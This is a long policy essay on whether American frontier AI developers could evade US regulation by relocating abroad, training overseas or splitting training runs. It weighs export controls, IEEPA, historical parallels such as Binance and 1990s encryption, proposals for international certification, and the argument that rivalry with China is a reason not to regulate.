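The government could cut off a departing developer's funding under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets the president block transactions and freeze property during a declared emergency. The company couldn't use its American bank accounts or raise money from American investors. Foreign banks would probably refuse to serve it too, because every major international bank wants to keep doing business in the United States. The company might struggle even to pay salaries. Anyone who wilfully broke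 the president's order, including a banker or shipping agent who knowingly helped the company, could face up to 20 years in prison.

The intellectual property includes the model's weights, the code that trains it and the results of years of experiments. These are files, so a company could copy them abroad quickly. Redwood Research argues that the move would be hard to hide, because a highly capable model would suddenly appear in a company that had not visibly trained one. If moving the files were illegal, prosecutors could arrest the managers responsible.

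A desperate company might abandon all this and start again. How long that took would depend mostly on its access to chips. In 2024 xAI said it had built a data centre in Memphis with 100,000 Nvidia chips in 122 days, so a rich company with unrestricted access to chips might be training again within months. The US government could deny it that access, and under the foreign direct product rule could also press chip factories abroad to refuse the company's orders, as it did with Huawei.

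Suppose the company moved its latest weights abroad but then lost a year of training. Chinese developers are about six and a half months behind the best American models, so they would probably have overtaken the company by the end of that year. It would no longer be at the frontier, and American law could still bind every company there. But the weights it took abroad would be as dangerous as when it left, and American officials could no longer order it to secure them.

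The time needed to rebuild also affects which laws are worth leaving to avoid. If rebuilding takes 18 months, a company ordered to stop training for a year would lose less time by obeying. If the law permanently banned training more capable models, leaving might be the only way to keep training them, however expensive it was.

### Gaps in the president's powers

Some of the controls that would stop a developer from leaving do not exist yet. In late 2026 an American company could generally send advanced chips to Britain without a licence, because the rules focus on China and countries through which chips might reach it. There is also no standing control on exporting model weights, since BIS abandoned its January 2025 AI diffusion rule. That rule would also have required companies to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. Without it, a company could gradually move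 its data centres abroad as it grew, though Redwood Research expects that this would provoke the government too.

However, the government can create a new control very quickly. BIS can privately send a company an "is informed" letter saying that it now needs a licence for a particular export. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly for exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China.

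On 12 June 2026 the US government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic, from using two of the company's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, anywhere in the world. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, reports that the company had disabled both models for everyone by midnight. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. On 30 June Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls, in a post reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026).

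The episode is strong evidence that the US government can stop a developer within hours, but weaker evidence that it can do so lawfully. The main objection in the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is that someone who types a question and reads the answer never receives the model. The Export Administration Regulations restrict "releasing" technology to foreigners, and the Bureau of Industry and Security had previously said that potential access alone is not a release.

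This objection is much less useful to a company that wants to leave, because the company would have to send the weights themselves abroad. The essay accepts that giving someone access to weights is probably a release of technology. The exception for published software wouldn't help either if the weights remained secret.

The government would still have to justify a new order. In June it cited a rule on military-intelligence uses in a limited set of countries, including China and Russia, although the order covered foreigners from every country. It also cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology. Four Members of Congress (2026), two from each party, asked what evidence the department had of a military-intelligence use and whether it had consulted as required. According to S&P Global (2026), the head of BIS later told Congress that there had been no review by other agencies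 and that none was necessary. If a company moved to London, officials would find it harder to argue that Chinese or Russian military intelligence would use its model. They could instead write a new regulation, which the company would probably struggle to overturn quickly because Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual procedures and court review.

Speed is a bigger problem for controls on weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could send abroad in about 27 minutes. A company that copied its weights before receiving a letter might not have broken any rule. The R Street Institute argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, which suggests that officials should rely more on controlling chips than on controlling files.

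A company could also publish its weights, which would put them outside the EAR and free the model from American control. The company itself would still be under American control because its staff and data centres would remain in the United States. Publishing would also give its most valuable product to its competitors.

IEEPA has different gaps. The president must declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad, and an American company's wish to leave is a domestic problem. The president would have to argue that the threat is what foreign governments could do with the company's models. Courts have rarely rejected such declarations, but the argument would be more convincing for a move to a hostile country than for a move to Britain.

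The law also applies only to property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. Relocation creates such an interest even for an American-owned company, which might otherwise argue that its money and computers don't qualify. The company would have to transfer property to a foreign subsidiary or pay a foreign landlord. Redwood Research similarly argues that a company could hardly leave without dealing with foreigners.

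IEEPA is harder to apply to weights, because Congress has barred the president from using it to restrict "informational materials" such as books and films. In 2020 two federal courts blocked parts of the first Trump administration's action against TikTok partly for this reason. A developer could argue that weights are informational materials too. The exemption traditionally covers works that already exist, so it might protect a finished model but not the next training run. It also wouldn't protect chips or bank accounts. The EAR rest on a different statute without this exemption, so the government would probably use them for the weights and chips, and IEEPA for the money.

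In February 2026, the Supreme Court held by 6 to 3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA doesn't authorise tariffs. Redwood Research mentions the ruling only in a footnote, where it distinguishes a tax from an absolute restriction. That distinction seems right, since the statute expressly lets the president block or prohibit transactions but doesn't mention tariffs. However, three of the six justices in the majority argued that Congress must clearly authorise a president to take actions of great economic importance. A company could use that reasoning against an order that stopped a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars from leaving the US, though freezing property is a much more familiar use of IEEPA than taxing imports.

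### Staff who emigrate

Individual employees can leave much more easily than the company. American citizens are normally free to live and work abroad, and IEEPA exempts ordinary travel from the powers it gives the president. Redwood Research accepts that individuals could leave with their private money but thinks what they remember would not be enough to compete with American companies.

Anthropic's history casts some doubt on this. Former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021 without OpenAI's weights or chips, and about three years later its best model was competing with OpenAI's. Skilled people can therefore build a frontier developer from scratch. But Anthropic had American investors and cloud companies behind it. Mistral, which former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers founded in Paris in 2023, is still behind. Emigrants from the US would need another source of money and chips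 on that scale, perhaps a rich Gulf government.

The US government could make leaving harder. In October 2022, BIS required Americans to get a licence before supporting the production of certain advanced chips in China, even if they worked for a Chinese company. Many American engineers stopped work soon afterwards. The legal power behind that rule covers support for particular activities, such as foreign weapons programmes and military intelligence, so it would be difficult to extend to civilian AI research in France. Trade-secret law could be used against an employee who took confidential code, but not against one who took only general skills.

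If researchers emigrate, a frontier developer could end up beyond the reach of US law, but this would take longer than if an existing developer relocated. A few hundred researchers could probably not move a frontier developer abroad next month, but with enough chips they might create a new one there in a few years.

### Whether a president would block the move

All these powers depend on a president who wants to use them. A president who dislikes regulation might sympathise with a company fleeing it, and the Trump administration has licensed the sale of hundreds of thousands of AI chips to China. Redwood Research replies that chip sales earn money for American companies, whereas a departing developer would take its profits and technology abroad. A later administration could also stop chip sales, but it couldn't easily make a company come back.

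The June order supports this reply. Just Security calls it a remarkable contrast with the administration's "hands off" approach to exports of AI models. The administration had withdrawn the AI diffusion rule as too burdensome, yet it shut down two models in one evening. The order is imperfect evidence, because the government was already in a dispute with Anthropic, and a president might be more lenient with a company he liked. In February the Department of War had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and some observers wondered whether officials were targeting the company.

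Governments have also stopped companies from leaving when much less was at stake. In 2016 the drug maker Pfizer planned to merge with Allergan for $160 billion and move its legal home to Ireland, where it would pay less tax. The Treasury issued new rules that removed much of the benefit, and Pfizer cancelled the deal two days later. Pfizer had intended to keep its operational headquarters in New York, so this was a far smaller departure than a frontier developer would need to make.

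The developer might move to an allied country, which would make a blockade more awkward. Redwood Research points out that the US government has pressured allies before, for example by threatening European companies with sanctions if they traded with Iran. The government could also limit the diplomatic damage by prosecuting only the company's leaders and cutting off particular American services.

A president who opposed an AI law could help the company more easily by enforcing the law weakly than by letting the company leave. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, for example, the Secretary of Commerce, who works for the president, decides whether to suspend a dangerous model. If enforcement were weak, the company would have little reason to leave. A hostile president therefore weakens the premise that the government will use its power more than the premise that companies can't escape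 it.

### Binance

American law may still reach a company outside the United States if the company needs American customers or banks. Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, is an example. Changpeng Zhao started it in China in 2017, but it soon left and for years claimed to have no headquarters. In 2019 it announced that it would block American users and set up a separate exchange for them, but it secretly kept many of its biggest American traders on the main exchange.

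In November 2023 Binance pleaded guilty in a federal court in Seattle. It admitted running an unlicensed money transmitting business, failing to maintain proper controls against money laundering, and violating sanctions under IEEPA by letting Americans trade with users in Iran. It agreed to pay $4.3 billion and accept outside monitors. Its chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, lived in the United Arab Emirates, which has no extradition treaty with the United States, but he flew to Seattle, pleaded guilty and resigned. He later served four months in prison.

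Prosecutors could charge Binance because it had served Americans, wherever its offices were. It probably settled because an exchange needs banks that deal in dollars and large traders who want to stay on good terms with American regulators, and because Zhao would have risked arrest whenever he travelled. A frontier developer that moved abroad but kept selling to American companies would be similarly exposed. In some ways it would be more exposed, because it would need a continuing supply of advanced chips, while Binance could run on ordinary rented servers.

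The comparison with Binance is weaker for a developer that sells nothing to Americans. Binance committed its crimes through its dealings with American users, but a company that trained a model in Abu Dhabi and used it only internally would have no such dealings. If a foreign government paid for the work, the company would also depend less on dollar banking. The US government could still try to deny it chips.

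Binance also operated for six years before it pleaded guilty. A fine can recover some of the profits from illegal trading, but it can't undo an attack made with a dangerous model. Even a successful prosecution depends on the government's continued support, as President Trump showed when he pardoned Zhao in October 2025.

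## Moving training and release to allied countries

A developer can stay in the United States and still move a regulated activity to a country with laxer rules, a practice called regulatory arbitrage. It keeps its headquarters, its American investors and most of its staff, but trains a model in Norway, for example, or releases it first in Singapore. This costs far less than relocating the company, and a president has less reason to stop it because the company remains American. Whether the move puts the activity outside a particular rule's reach depends mostly on how the legislature wrote the rule.

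### Ways to move the work

The table shows whether three kinds of American rule would still apply.

| What the developer does | Rule on the American parent | Rule on training in the US | Rule on sale in the US |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trains in an overseas data centre | Applies | Doesn't apply | Applies once Americans can buy the model |
| Gives the work to a foreign subsidiary | Applies if the statute covers companies under American control | Doesn't apply to work done abroad | Applies once Americans can buy the model |
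| Releases the model abroad first | Applies if it covers release anywhere | Applies to the training | Applies only from the American release |
| Splits a training run between countries | Applies if it counts all the compute | Applies to the American part, which may fall below the threshold | Applies to the finished model |
| Redefines the activity | Applies if the duty depends on the company's size or spending | May not apply | May not apply |

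The simplest move is to train abroad. Engineers in San Francisco can start a training run on chips in Norway. The run's computing operations would still count toward the threshold in California's SB 53. American officials couldn't inspect the Norwegian building without Norway's consent, but they could demand the company's records in San Francisco and fine it if it refused.

A foreign subsidiary is a separate legal entity, but Congress can write a law to cover foreign companies under American control, as it did for employment discrimination. The subsidiary would probably also need its parent's training code, and sending that code abroad is an export that the US government could control.

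A developer gains little by releasing a model abroad first. It gives up American revenue in the meantime, and if it publishes the weights in Singapore, Americans can download them the same day. The tactic is more useful to a company that wants to start earning money while an American regulator is still reviewing the model.

A developer could avoid a compute threshold that applies to each data centre separately by splitting a training run between countries. If a model needs 1.5 × 10^26 operations and the developer performs half in Virginia and half in Norway, each site performs 7.5 × 10^25, which is below the usual threshold of 10^26. The two sites could work at the same time and exchange updates, much as Google used several data centres to train Gemini Ultra. Or the developer could train in Virginia first, then send the weights to Norway and continue there. Neither method would avoid SB 53,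 which counts all the operations that go into a model. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) recommends that data-centre operators report frontier training runs, partly so that regulators notice when a developer has split one among several providers.

Yew and colleagues illustrate redefinition with an example from farming. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to cause mutations instead. The resulting crops had similar qualities but did not legally count as genetically modified. An AI company could similarly market a teaching tool as a general-purpose model to avoid the EU AI Act's stricter rules for systems meant for education. A developer might also avoid an allied country's civilian AI law by training a model for its defence ministry. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty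 AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that exemptions for defence and national security recur across the countries it covers, and that the rules for such work are often unpublished.

There is little evidence so far that companies do any of this to avoid AI laws. Yew and colleagues concede that most of their examples are hypothetical, since the AI Act is still new. They cite an estimate that bringing a system into compliance with the Act could cost up to €400,000. A small company might move to avoid that cost, but a frontier developer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model is unlikely to reorganise its training to save so little. A ban on training above some level of capability would give it a much stronger reason to do so.

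### American compute abroad

Moving training abroad only helps a frontier developer if it can use enough chips there. American developers announced several large foreign projects in 2025.

| Place | Developer | Plan when announced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abu Dhabi, United Arab Emirates | OpenAI | Stargate UAE: 1 gigawatt, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026 |
| Saudi Arabia | xAI | 500 megawatts, with the Saudi company Humain |
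| Narvik, Norway | OpenAI | 230 megawatts, with a possible 290 more |
| Visakhapatnam, India | Google | About a gigawatt, as part of a $15 billion investment over five years |

These are plans, which companies often delay or change. They are also small compared with the companies' plans at home. OpenAI's two sites would total 1.23 gigawatts without the Norwegian extension, while OpenAI and its partners had pledged to build 10 gigawatts in the United States.

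But even the 200-megawatt first stage in Abu Dhabi would be big enough for a frontier training run. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, so the site could power about 140,000 of them. On the earlier estimate that 10^26 operations take 2.9 million chip-days, they would need about three weeks. Newer chips would finish sooner with the same power.

Developers don't publish how they divide their foreign capacity between training and serving customers. They also have reasons other than regulation to build abroad, such as cheap power, Gulf investment and nearby customers, and in 2025 there were hardly any American rules on frontier AI to escape. The projects therefore aren't evidence of regulatory arbitrage, but they would make it cheaper later. A company with a large data centre in Abu Dhabi can move a training run there without building anything.

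Washington has more control over some of these sites than others. In 2023 it began requiring licences for advanced chips going to countries such as the UAE and Saudi Arabia, partly because it feared that Chinese companies would use them remotely, according to Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025). In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised two companies, the UAE's G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. A GB300 is more than twice as fast as an H100, so either purchase would be enough for a 10^26 run in under six weeks. The department could make a licence depend on how the buyer uses the chips. It can't do the same for Norway, where American companies can generally send chips without a licence.

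### The half-at-home rule

The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule of January 2025 would have limited how much computing power American companies could move abroad. It sorted countries into three tiers. The first contained 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, and the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) promised them chips without restrictions. Most countries were in the second tier, where the rule capped imports at roughly 50,000 advanced chips per country through 2027. The third contained adversaries such as China, which could buy almost none.

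An American company could avoid those caps by becoming a "universal validated end user", which gave it blanket permission to build data centres in most middle-tier countries. In return, it had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States. It could put no more than a quarter outside the first tier, and no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country. A company with a million chips would have needed to keep at least 500,000 in the United States, and could have put up to 250,000 in middle-tier countries, with at most 70,000 in the UAE.

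The limit would have done little to stop a developer from training abroad, because it applied to the company's total compute and didn't specify where the company had to train its best model. If the chips were H100s, the 500,000 the company could keep abroad would complete a 10^26 run in about six days, and the 70,000 in the UAE would take about six weeks. A company that wanted to build only in first-tier countries didn't need the special status, so it didn't have to keep half its compute at home.

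A separate part of the rule would have been more useful because it applied directly to the model, wherever the company kept the rest of its chips. It restricted the export and overseas training of closed models above a threshold that no model had yet reached. But it exempted open-weight models, and companies that met security standards could still have kept controlled weights in first- and second-tier countries.

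Oracle called the rule "the most destructive to ever hit the U.S. technology industry". Nvidia also lobbied against it, and both companies stood to profit from selling more abroad. The Trump administration abandoned the rule just before companies had to comply with it, according to *America's AI chip rules keep changing* in Tom's Hardware.

### When undercutting pays

An ally might adopt laxer rules than its neighbours to attract American developers. Suppose two countries, A and B, compete for AI investment worth 10 units, and each chooses strict or lax rules. If they choose the same rules, each gets 5. If only one is lax, it gets 9 and the other gets 1. Each lax country also allows training that causes expected harm of 3 units to both countries, because a cyberattack or a pandemic can cross borders.

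| | B is strict | B is lax |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A is strict** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets −2, B gets 6 |
| **A is lax** | A gets 6, B gets −2 | A gets −1, B gets −1 |

A does better by being lax whether B is strict (6 rather than 5) or lax (−1 rather than −2). B reasons the same way, so both end up lax with −1 each, although both would have had 5 under strict rules. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Undercutting here only moves investment from one country to the other, while adding to the risk for both.

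A country that undercuts gains 4 units of investment and suffers 3 units of the resulting harm. It ignores the other 3 units, which fall on its neighbour. If its own share of the harm rose above 4, undercutting would leave it worse off, whatever the other country did. Governments that take the risks seriously therefore have less reason to undercut.

American control of chips can make undercutting less attractive. Suppose that, with probability *p*, Washington refuses chips to a country with lax rules. That country then attracts no AI investment, but it adds no risk either, because nobody can train a frontier model there. If B is strict, A's expected payoff from undercutting falls to 6 × (1 − *p*). A gets 5 by staying strict, so it does better by undercutting only if *p* is less than one in six. If the harm to each country were 1 instead of 3, undercutting would be more attractive, and *p*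 would have to be at least three in eight to deter it.

This works only if Washington wants strict rules. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and urged Europe to avoid it. If Washington rewarded lax rules with easier access to chips, countries would have more reason to undercut stricter rules elsewhere.

The game also assumes that countries choose only once. If they choose every year, each can stay strict until the other undercuts it and then be lax forever. Undercutting then gives a country 6 this year and −1 every year after, instead of 5 every year. With these numbers, a country gains nothing by undercutting if it values next year's payoff at least a seventh as much as this year's. But a data centre lasts for many years, so a country may keep the investment it won even after its neighbour retaliates.

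### What the allies have done

Britain and the EU have both held back on regulation, but neither clearly fits the model. Before the 2024 election, Britain's Labour Party promised to introduce binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models, but by autumn 2026 its government had not introduced a bill to do so. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, but only with the companies' agreement. A developer that trained a model in Britain would therefore face no British law written for frontier AI. The government has also created "AI growth zones", where data centres get faster planning approval and better access to power. But high electricity prices are a reason not to train in Britain, and may well matter more than the absence of a law.

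The EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff. Most of these duties will now apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI in already regulated products, such as medical devices, will apply from August 2028. Supporters said that the technical standards weren't ready and that the rules were hurting European competitiveness. The delay doesn't cover the duties for the most advanced general-purpose models, so it helps employers and makers of medical devices much more than it helps OpenAI.

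The United States has no federal law on frontier safety, so its allies have had little to undercut so far. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) finds that most measures to manage the risks of advanced AI are still voluntary, and that only a few jurisdictions are making some of them legal requirements. The allies' current conduct is therefore weak evidence of what they would do if Congress passed strict rules and American developers looked for somewhere else to train.

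### Encryption in the 1990s

American companies have used foreign subsidiaries to get around technology rules before. For much of the 1990s, they generally needed a special licence to export encryption with keys of more than 40 bits, because the government wanted to be able to read foreign communications. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so longer keys take longer to guess.

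A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion (2^40) possible values. In 1997 a graduate student at Berkeley used about 250 computers to find a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possible values, so the same computers would have needed about 26 years.

Americans could use or import encryption of any strength, but the export limits affected them too. Most software companies didn't want to make separate versions for Americans and foreigners, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*. The government used this reluctance to influence which encryption was available in the United States, and offered easier export terms for products that let an authorised party recover the key.

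Foreign companies took advantage of the limits. The German company Brokat sold banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers, and by 1998 it had half the European market for internet banking software. In June 1999, *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues) counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 in December 1997. Britain made 139 of them and Germany 104. At least 167 used strong algorithms with keys longer than 56 bits, and the foreign products were on average comparable in quality to American ones.

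This count has weaknesses as evidence against export controls. Americans for Computer Privacy, a coalition that lobbied against the controls, paid for part of the study. The researchers counted products, not sales, so an obscure program counted as much as one with millions of users. An earlier count found 963 American products, more than the foreign total in 1999. Foreign companies would have made some of their products even without the American limits. But the study shows that a foreigner who wanted strong encryption could buy it from a non-American company.

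RSA Data Security was a Californian company whose encryption protected much of the early commercial internet. In January 1999 it announced a subsidiary in Brisbane, Australia, after months of negotiations with the Commerce Department, according to American Banker's *Australia Deal Sets Stage for RSA Encryption Parley* (1999). The subsidiary hired Eric Young and Tim Hudson, two Australians who had written SSLeay, a popular free program for securing internet connections. They turned it into a commercial product that RSA could sell abroad with keys of any length and without special licences. RSA's president, Jim Bidzos, told Tech Monitor that moving production offshore was the only way to compete with foreign rivals in global markets.

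The Commerce Department approved RSA's Australian arrangement on the condition that RSA use no American technology or personnel to make the product, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in *RSA's Australian deal* (Bellovin, 1999). The export rules covered what Americans made or helped to make, so they did not cover an Australian program written by Australian programmers, even if an American company owned it. Broiles (1999), writing on the same mailing list, thought that Sun and another American company, C2Net, had already used the same strategy.

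Australia gained jobs and some prestige. The journalist John Davidson reported that Queensland's premier was due to open the multimillion-dollar centre. In December 1998, 33 countries, including Australia, had agreed on common limits for encryption exports, which might have closed the gap. But each government had to implement the agreement itself, and Bidzos warned that it would have no effect unless they all did so uniformly.

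A year after RSA's announcement, the US government lifted most of its limits on encryption exports. New regulations let American companies sell encryption of any strength to foreign businesses and individuals without a licence, in most cases after a single technical review (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Announces Streamlined Encryption Export Regulations*, 2000). RSA's subsidiary was only one of several reasons for the change. Online commerce needed strong encryption, the software industry had lobbied for years, and in 1999 a federal appeals court had ruled that the controls on encryption source code violated the First Amendment.

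### When the product needs scarce chips

A frontier developer could not easily do what RSA did. Young and Hudson had already written their program, and they needed only ordinary computers to improve it. A foreign subsidiary would need tens of thousands of advanced chips to train a frontier model, and the US government can attach conditions to exports of those chips. It did this with G42, which had to sell its stakes in Chinese companies, remove its Huawei equipment and work with Microsoft before it could get Nvidia chips. The negotiations took months, but they show that the US can use chips to change how a foreign company behaves. It could also require a foreign data centre to train only models that met American safety rules.

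The condition that RSA accepted would be much harsher for an AI developer. A London subsidiary that could use no American technology or staff would have to do without its parent's code, weights and researchers, as well as Nvidia's chips. RSA could find a good free program in Brisbane to start from, but an AI company that started from a Chinese open-weight model would be months behind the frontier.

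Frontier AI still resembles encryption in some ways, despite its need for chips. Finished weights are as easy to copy as RSA's software was, and chips already abroad keep working. If Congress passed a strict law in 2028, a data centre in Abu Dhabi that had received its chips in 2026 could still train a model, unless the original licence forbade it or the operator was an American company covered by the new law. Washington could refuse only future chips and technical support. Its influence also depends on there being no other supplier. In January 2025 the Carnegie Endowment found no sign that Huawei had built data centres with its own advanced AI chips outside China, but warned that American leverage would weaken if China learned to make such chips in large numbers.

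### Certifying countries

If allies agreed on minimum rules and enforced them, a developer would gain much less by moving work from one to another. Trager and colleagues propose a system called jurisdictional certification, in which an International AI Organization would certify that a country had adopted the agreed standards and could enforce them. Each country would then regulate its own companies. Members would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export chips to them.

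Civil aviation works in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets minimum standards, and national authorities license aircraft and pilots. China, for example, recognises a foreign pilot's licence if the issuing country applied standards at least as strict as the international minimum. Under the proposal, governments would license frontier training runs, the companies behind them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A licensed data centre couldn't rent computing power to an unlicensed developer, so a company that had avoided the rules in one member country couldn't rent chips in another.

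In the game above, country A gets 6 units instead of 5 by undercutting a strict neighbour. If it loses its certificate as a result, and the lost trade is worth more than 1 unit to it, undercutting leaves it worse off. A government might hesitate to impose such a penalty, since cutting off trade also hurts its own companies. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest making the trade bans a condition of certification, so that a member that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk losing its own certificate. They cite a review of international treaties suggesting that agreements enforced through trade and finance are the most likely to work.

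The import ban would be hard to enforce. A customs officer can check whether an aircraft has a certificate, but can't see whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a car's brakes. The problem is worse for software that customers use over the internet, and Trager and colleagues accept that export controls would have to keep evolving to deal with it. The ban would also have little effect on a model that its developer used only internally, because no product would cross the border.

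The organisation would also need to know a lot about frontier AI to write good standards, but leading companies and their governments would not want to share their secrets. The proposal reduces this problem by leaving inspections of the most advanced developers to their own governments. Members would then have to trust, for instance, that American officials were inspecting American companies properly. A country with weak inspections could attract developers while still holding a certificate, which is the undercutting the system is meant to prevent.

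The proposal covers only civilian AI, so a government could avoid the standards by moving a project into its defence ministry. The standards could also become outdated. The example threshold for licensing a model is 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the usual American threshold today, and according to the proposal, the number would need adjusting.

The agreement would be fragile if a big market left. Trager and colleagues warn that the departure of a few important members could lead others to leave, because each departure makes a certificate less valuable to those that remain. They suggest starting with a small group and expanding later. The group would be far more effective with the United States in it, but Washington would first need a frontier law for the organisation to certify. If the others started without the United States, their import ban would cut them off from the best models.

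## Rivalry with China as a reason not to regulate

Even if American law could reach every frontier developer and none could leave, Congress might decline to regulate them for fear of helping China. This is one of the Trump administration's main arguments against strict AI rules, and it has four premises.

1. Regulation slows American developers.
2. China will not restrain its own developers to match.
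3. The slowdown is large enough to cost the United States its lead.
4. Losing the lead would be worse than the risks that regulation would reduce.

Conclusion: the United States should not regulate frontier developers in ways that slow them down.

Someone can accept all of this and still think AI is very dangerous. If Chinese developers will build the same systems anyway, American rules only change who builds them first, and a person who fears those systems may fear them more if the Chinese government controlled them.

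### Who makes the argument

David Sacks, an investor and former White House AI czar who still advises the president, often argues that rivalry with China is a reason not to regulate AI. In June 2026 he warned that the United States could lose the race if it created an "FDA for AI", a regulator that would approve models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs. He put the American lead at six to nine months and said "every month counts", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, he wrote that the rest of the world "won't play by our rules", according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

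Kimi K3 is weak evidence for his view, because there was hardly any regulation to blame. The United States had no federal law on frontier safety, and California's law had been in force for six months and mostly required disclosure. In *An open letter to David Sacks*, Gary Marcus similarly argues that too much American regulation of AI is not why China is closing the gap.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has made the strongest claims about the stakes. On 23 June he said the biggest risk of AI was China getting ahead, above safety or job losses (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). On 8 September he said that if China pulled away, "nothing else would matter", including the American defence budget (Bloomberg, *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*). He has also stated the second premise, saying "We can't pause on AI.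 China won't pause" (NDTV Profit, *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*). But in May he had described China as "trailing substantially" (IANS, *China trails US in AI race, says Bessent*). A substantial lead would leave more room for regulation than the lead of six to nine months that worries Sacks.

On 13 September, President Trump accepted that AI needs some regulation but gave no details, and said that "whoever wins with AI wins" (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). A day later he wrote that a strong and smart president was the only guardrail AI needed, and that only China was happy about the campaign against AI and data centres (Associated Press, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a ‘SICK conspiracy’*, 2026). Vice President Vance wanted to "regulate smartly", but thought that companies asking for regulation looked like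 "a bit of a Trojan horse" (Yeni Şafak, *Trump claims 'sick conspiracy' on AI benefits China, touts US regulatory power*).

AI companies used to make this argument themselves. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes at length the advice that several of them sent the government on its AI Action Plan in March 2025. OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and claimed that state AI rules could undermine national security. Google asked the federal government to preempt state laws on frontier models. Anthropic wanted the government to remove barriers to deploying AI quickly, but also to develop the ability to test powerful models itself.

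By September 2026 some AI company leaders had changed their position. Amodei called for slower development, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to the Associated Press. Altman still wanted the government's help with international coordination, so he presumably thinks other countries' behaviour matters.

Koonin makes a more careful version of this argument. He expects that democracies would comply with an agreement to limit AI development, while authoritarian states could ignore it undetected. He calls rules that slow only Western developers "strategic abdication". But he would require American frontier developers to keep detailed records of capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and to open them to a government body. He also sees merit in letting that body demand fixes before a problem becomes public. He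 objects to prior approval and anything else that slows developers down, but most of SB 53 is compatible with his position.

### What China requires of its developers

China has regulated AI for years, so the claim that its companies face no rules is wrong. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that China already enforces a review of frontier models before release, while the United States is only phasing one in. They are right about the procedure, but the two reviews cover different dangers.

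The central rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. A company that offers a chatbot to the public in mainland China is responsible for what the chatbot produces. The company must uphold "core socialist values" and keep out content such as incitement to overthrow the government. If the service could influence public opinion, as nearly any public chatbot could, the company must also carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. More than 700 models had completed the filing by the end of 2025, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser.

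A technical standard from February 2024 defines what the assessment covers. The company needs at least 2,000 test questions on 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers in a sample must be acceptable. The risks include subversion, ethnic discrimination and violations of privacy or copyright, but not the ability to help someone make a biological weapon or to escape human control. Under the standard, companies should pay attention to those dangers, but it sets no test for them.

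Other Chinese rules deal with how people encounter AI. Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated content with a visible notice and a hidden mark in the file. Rules on human-like services, such as chatbots that act as a friend or partner, took effect in July 2026. The December 2025 draft of those rules would have required providers to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use and to have a person take over the conversation if a user threatened suicide.

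| Subject | China | California |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Registration before a public launch | Security assessment and filing | None |
| Political content | Banned if it threatens the state | No comparable rule |
| Labels on AI-generated content | Visible and hidden labels | Similar duties for large providers |
| Human-like chatbots | Rules since July 2026 | Rules on disclosure and self-harm since January 2026 |
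| Catastrophic risk | Non-binding guidance | Developer must publish and follow a framework |
| Models used only internally | Exempt from the Interim Measures | Framework must cover their risks |

The Chinese rules can delay releases. Abiri reports that Baidu had to hold back its chatbot ERNIE Bot for about six months in 2023 while regulators completed the assessment, but that most leading models later got through within weeks. The Chinese government had softened the measures before they took effect, dropping a general licensing requirement and a demand for accurate output that no developer could have met. It therefore seems willing to relax its rules when they threaten to slow the industry.

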